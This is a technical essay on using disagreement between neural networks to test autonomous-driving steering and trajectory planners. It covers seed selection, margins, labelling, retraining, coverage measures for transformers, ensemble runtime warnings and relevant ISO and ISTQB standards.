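Before releasing a driving system, a developer can use disagreement between networks to decide which conditions need more testing. Generating the test images takes little computing time. Most of the effort goes into training extra networks, checking images by hand and repeating the test drives after every change.

### Networks, seeds and a margin

The search needs at least two other networks that do the same job as the one due for release. Earlier releases are already available, but they were trained on many of the same recordings and probably share some of the new network's mistakes. A network with a different design, trained on recordings from other roads, is a better choice but requires a full training run. It also has to drive well, or its own mistakes will cause most of the disagreements. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving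 Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained many copies of DAVE-2 and kept only those that could drive several laps in a simulator without crashing or leaving the track. The same test would be sensible here. It is uncertain which mix of networks works best, because Pei and colleagues compared the effects of size and training data only on digit recognition.

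Seed images should come from many separate places. The developer should divide them by road, not by frame, and reserve some roads for the final test. This takes little time if the recordings exist, but filling a gap, such as night or snow, requires more driving.

The developer can base the margin on how much the networks normally differ. If their steering angles differ by less than 0.12 radians on 99.5% of 4,000 unaltered seeds, a margin of 0.12 flags the other 20 before the search begins. A person should look at those 20 directly, and the search can start from the remaining 3,980. This margin doesn't measure danger, so the developer should also calculate how far a difference of that size would move the car at the speed of each recording. The margin must then stay fixed, because a developer who adjusts it after the search can produce almost any number of errors.

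### Searching, sorting and labelling

Searching from 2,000 seeds would take about 17 minutes at the speed that Pei and colleagues report and up to six hours at the speed that Matos Júnior and colleagues measured. That is short enough for the developer to repeat the search from the same seeds, once with the coverage term switched off and once with random changes of the same kind and size. If these repeat searches find as many separate weaknesses as the original, the coverage term isn't worth keeping. The developer would learn more about a steering network from this comparison than from the published results on digits.

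If the search produces 1,500 disagreements, the developer can group them by place, kind of change, steering direction and which network disagrees with the others. The groups are only a guess at the causes. Grouping by place would separate low sun on a bridge from low sun in a forest, although one fault may explain both. An engineer can check a guess by removing the suspected cause, for example by brightening only the shadow across the lane, and seeing whether the networks agree again, but this is slow.

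People then label a sample. If two people spend 20 seconds each on an image, all 1,500 take almost 17 hours, while a random sample of 200 takes just over two. If 70% of the sample are real errors, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

so the share among all 1,500 is probably between 64% and 76%. The labellers shouldn't know which network produced which angle, and they need a way to mark images on which nobody could steer or on which both angles are safe. A small group of disagreements may not appear in a random sample at all, so it makes sense to label a few images from each group as well.

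An AI model could do the labelling instead. ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers, recommends caution in its *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) when using one generative AI system to evaluate another, because the evaluating system may reproduce similar biases or errors. A model that labels road images could have the same problem if it and the steering networks learned from similar recordings.

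### Retraining and testing again

If an error also appears in closed-loop tests, the developer can add labelled images to the training data to correct it. There is little evidence that this repairs a steering network. DeepXplore showed a gain from retraining on digit recognition, and DeepTest showed one on a single driving recording with artificial weather added.

Retraining can also hide errors. If the developer labels the images by majority vote and retrains all three networks on them, all three learn the same mistake from every wrong label. They then disagree less often, but their steering may be no better. It is safer to retrain only the network due for release, leave the other two unchanged, and measure the result against human labels.

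ISTQB typically treats an updated network as a new system that must be tested again. For a driving system, that includes repeating the simulator drives, which take up to half an hour each and together will often take longer than the retraining.

The final test should use the roads held back at the start, with the same margin, step size and limit on steps as before. It should also include unaltered images and at least one kind of change not used in the retraining. Guo and colleagues note that testers commonly reuse tests selected in one round as seeds for the next. This saves effort during development but makes those images unsuitable for the final test. Even if none of 300 unrelated seeds leads to an error, up to about 1% of such seeds could still do so. A clean result from 300 neighbouring frames would be much weaker evidence.

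### When the output is a path

According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers now mostly build systems that output a trajectory instead of a steering angle. A trajectory is a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds, which a separate controller can turn into steering, braking and acceleration. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes such a planner as

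$$\pi_\theta : (I, M, E) \to \tau$$

where $I$ is the sensor data, $M$ the map, $E$ the state of the car, and $\tau$ the planned path.

The disagreement rule changes the most. An obvious substitute for the difference between two angles is the average distance between two paths,

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \lVert p_k - q_k \rVert$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the two planned positions at time $k$. But this can rank disagreements the wrong way round. Two plans that stay in the same lane at 15 and 14 metres per second are 1, 2 and 3 metres apart after one, two and three seconds, an average of 2 metres, and both may be perfectly safe. Two plans at the same speed that drift apart sideways by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres average only 0.53 metres, although one of them may leave the lane. A tester should therefore measure sideways and lengthwise distance separately.

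The tester can also check a planned path, unlike a steering angle, without a second network if the recording includes the positions of the road edges and other vehicles. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists collisions, time to collision, progress along the route and comfort among the ways to score such a path. Comparing networks is therefore mainly useful for recordings without position labels.

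Many planners also consider more than one path. *TransDiffuser* (2025) sorts current planners into those that build a path point by point, those that score a set of candidates and pick the best, and those based on diffusion models. Suppose network A passes a parked van on the left and network B passes it on the right. If A gave the right-hand path almost the same score, the two networks may have chosen different safe options. The tester can allow for this by comparing B's path with all of A's high-scoring candidates and counting a disagreement only if none is close.

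Diffusion planners start from random noise, so a single network can plan different paths from the same images. The tester has to use the same noise each time, or run each network repeatedly and check whether paths differ more between networks than between runs of the same network.

### Gradients, cameras and comparable networks

Gradients still work for most of these models, because a tester can compute the gradient of one planned point's sideways position just as for a steering angle. A diffusion planner takes more time and memory, since the calculation normally has to run back through every step of noise removal. When a planner picks from a fixed list of paths, as VADv2 does, its choice jumps from one path to another, so the gradient of the choice is zero almost everywhere. The paths' scores change smoothly, however, so the tester can use their gradients instead. If each path counts as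 a class, Pei and colleagues' original objective for classifiers applies unchanged, although the tester should first group paths that are nearly the same. For a language model that outputs its plan as text, the tester can similarly use the gradients of the word probabilities.

Realistic changes are harder to generate when a network takes images from several cameras and past frames. With six cameras and four moments in time, and images the size of a Udacity frame, the search can adjust about 22 million pixel values. This makes disagreements easier to find, but it is harder to trust that they could occur on a real road. For a change to be realistic, rain has to appear in every camera, dirt on one lens has to stay in the same place from frame to frame, and a pedestrian in two overlapping views has to match. Darkening all the images by the same amount is still easy.

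Comparable networks are also harder to get. Training a second large planner costs far more than training another DAVE-2, and two planners may use different sensors, in which case the same altered images can't be used to test both. A simulator avoids the sensor problem because each system can drive the same route with its own sensors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tested four such systems with one method, CCTest.

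*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) compares simulators on three driving systems: DAVE-2, a vision transformer, and TCP, which predicts a path and the controls together. In one example, a car left its lane in one simulator and stayed in it in another. A classifier trained on earlier results predicted which tests the simulators would disagree on, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen disagreement above a randomly chosen agreement, so guessing would give 0.5. A developer could use these predictions to skip tests whose failures probably come from a single simulator. The comparison works for newer designs, but because it compares simulators rather than networks, it doesn't show whether two transformers make independent mistakes.

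### Counting neurons in a transformer

A transformer splits an image into small patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others. Each neuron in its feed-forward layers produces a separate output for every patch, so a layer with 3,000 neurons produces 600,000 outputs for an image of 200 patches. The tester has to combine each neuron's outputs across patches or count them separately, as with the outputs of a convolutional filter at different positions. Neuron coverage also doesn't measure how patches influence one another, which is central to how a transformer works.

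Measures based on pairs of neurons quickly become impractical as networks grow. Two layers of 3,000 neurons each have 9 million pairs between them, compared with about 206,000 pairs in all the hidden layers of DAVE-orig. Ren and colleagues left out criteria whose computing time grows too fast with the size of the model.

DeepXplore's coverage term can activate new neurons more easily in many transformers, because they use a smooth activation function instead of a ReLU, and a neuron with a negative weighted sum still has a gradient. But such a neuron also passes on a small value, so an output below zero no longer means that the neuron is off.

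None of this shows that tests with higher coverage find more driving failures in newer models. Ren and colleagues' results on transformers come from text. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites an experiment by Trujillo and colleagues on two networks that learned by trial and error to play Mountain Car, a simple game about getting a car up a hill. High neuron coverage was not associated with high scores. This is weak evidence about testing, because a network can play badly whether its inputs activate few neurons or many.

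### Disagreement as a warning on the road

Networks can also be compared while the car drives. Several networks receive each camera image, and the system gives a warning when their steering angles spread too far apart. For $N$ networks with angles $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and mean $\bar{y}$, the spread is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - \bar{y})^2$$

Grewal and colleagues tested this on recorded drives from a simulator, in which other copies of DAVE-2 had left the track 265 times. Some had been run at night or in rain, snow or fog after training only on sunny drives, and others had been trained with deliberate faults. Grewal and colleagues trained their own networks on the same sunny images, with different random starting weights. They set the warning level from ordinary sunny laps and checked whether the spread rose above it one, two or three seconds before each failure. The table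 gives averages over the three warning times.

| Monitor | Failures predicted | Warnings that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| 10 networks | 96% | 79% | under 5 ms |
| 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| One network with dropout, run 32 times | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | over 100 times an ensemble's |

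SelfOracle measures how badly a compression network rebuilds the camera image. ThirdEye scored lower here than the 98% that Stocco and colleagues had reported for it.

Using 50 networks instead of five did not catch more failures, but it reduced false alarms from about 28 to about four for every 100 correct warnings. Both groups are fast enough to process 20 images a second, or one every 50 milliseconds, even on the desktop processor that Grewal and colleagues used without a graphics card. This speed is possible because DAVE-2 is tiny, and running five large planners in a car would be much harder.

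Warnings are less reliable the earlier they come. Five networks predicted every failure one second before it happened, 97% two seconds before and 84% three seconds before. At its simulated speed of 30 mph, the car travels about 40 metres in three seconds.

Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles caught most failures "without any false alarms". For ensembles of five networks, this was true of the drives with training faults, but in the most severe weather 58% of their warnings were false.

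The false alarms would also matter more on a real road, where failures are rare. The warning level for the ensembles allows about one false alarm in every 1,000 time windows of normal driving. With one-second windows, that is 3.6 an hour. If the car failed once in 100 hours, the driver would get about 360 false alarms for each real failure.

The results do support one part of DeepXplore's reasoning: networks with the same gap in their training data can still disagree about conditions in that gap. All the networks learned from the same sunny images, yet they disagreed at night and in snow, and disagreement among five of them predicted every failure in severe weather. Training had apparently fixed their steering only for conditions like those in the recordings, and in other conditions each network's output depended on its random starting weights. Networks can't be expected to disagree in this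 way about a bad habit that the recordings contain, such as a driver always cutting corners.

*Arguing Machines* demonstrated a comparison of this kind in a real car. The researchers fitted a Tesla Model S with a small computer that ran a second steering network alongside the car's first-generation Autopilot. A display showed both steering commands and notified the driver when they disagreed. Although Autopilot was a commercial product, researchers added the second network, so this isn't evidence that a carmaker uses the method. The demonstration shows that the comparison can run in real time, but doesn't establish how many dangerous moments it catches.

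### Standards and guidance

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 29119-11, *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), has a chapter on white-box testing of neural networks, but its definitions of coverage differ from those in the research. It defines neuron coverage as the share of neurons with an activation above zero and uses "threshold coverage" for any threshold between 0 and 1, so Pei and colleagues' figures at 0.75 are threshold coverage. For sign-sign coverage, Sun and colleagues require the other neurons in the earlier layer to stay on or off, while ISO/IEC requires this of the other neurons in the later layer. The report also defines a "false positive" as a failed test that the tester reports as passed, which is the opposite of the usual meaning. Anyone who reports coverage should state the formula used.

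The same document defines differential testing as comparing a system with an alternative version that serves as a "pseudo-oracle", which it defines as an independently derived variant. DeepXplore's three steering networks fit that definition poorly because they have similar designs and were trained on the same recordings.

The Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, criticizes the report for giving each coverage measure only a couple of sentences and not explaining how valid the measure is for different inputs and network designs. It concludes that the report doesn't describe the state of the art. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the report as published.

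ISTQB's April 2026 syllabus covers neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage and boundary coverage, and recommends them mainly for finding parts of a network that the tests left inactive. It cautions that coverage alone doesn't guarantee that a network can handle real-world variation, since the right neurons may activate for the wrong reasons. It also notes that few commercial tools support these measures. For boundary coverage, the syllabus counts a neuron once if any test pushes it outside its training range, whereas Ma and colleagues count the upper and lower limits separately. For the DAVE-2 network in which tests pushed 206 of 1,560 neurons above their training maximum and none below their minimum, boundary coverage is 13.2% by ISTQB's definition and 6.6% by Ma and colleagues'.

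Under a newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), testers first identify what could go wrong with a system and then choose techniques based on those risks. The final draft has about two pages on specialist coverage measures.

The standards for road vehicles are more general still. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers the risk that a vehicle behaves unsafely because an AI component's output is inadequate. It describes properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but ISO states that the document doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. *Introducing ISO/PAS 8800* (2025), by the testing company SGS, presents it as a companion to ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of a vehicle's electronics, and to ISO 21448. Grewal and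 colleagues cite ISO 21448 for the two sources of failure they tested, unfamiliar conditions outside the car and weaknesses inside the system. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

A safety argument that uses a coverage percentage needs a reason why that percentage bears on a particular risk, and the evidence from steering networks doesn't yet supply one. The argument would be easier to defend if it instead included the conditions in which the networks disagreed, the share of disagreements that people confirmed as errors, and the results of driving in those conditions before and after retraining.
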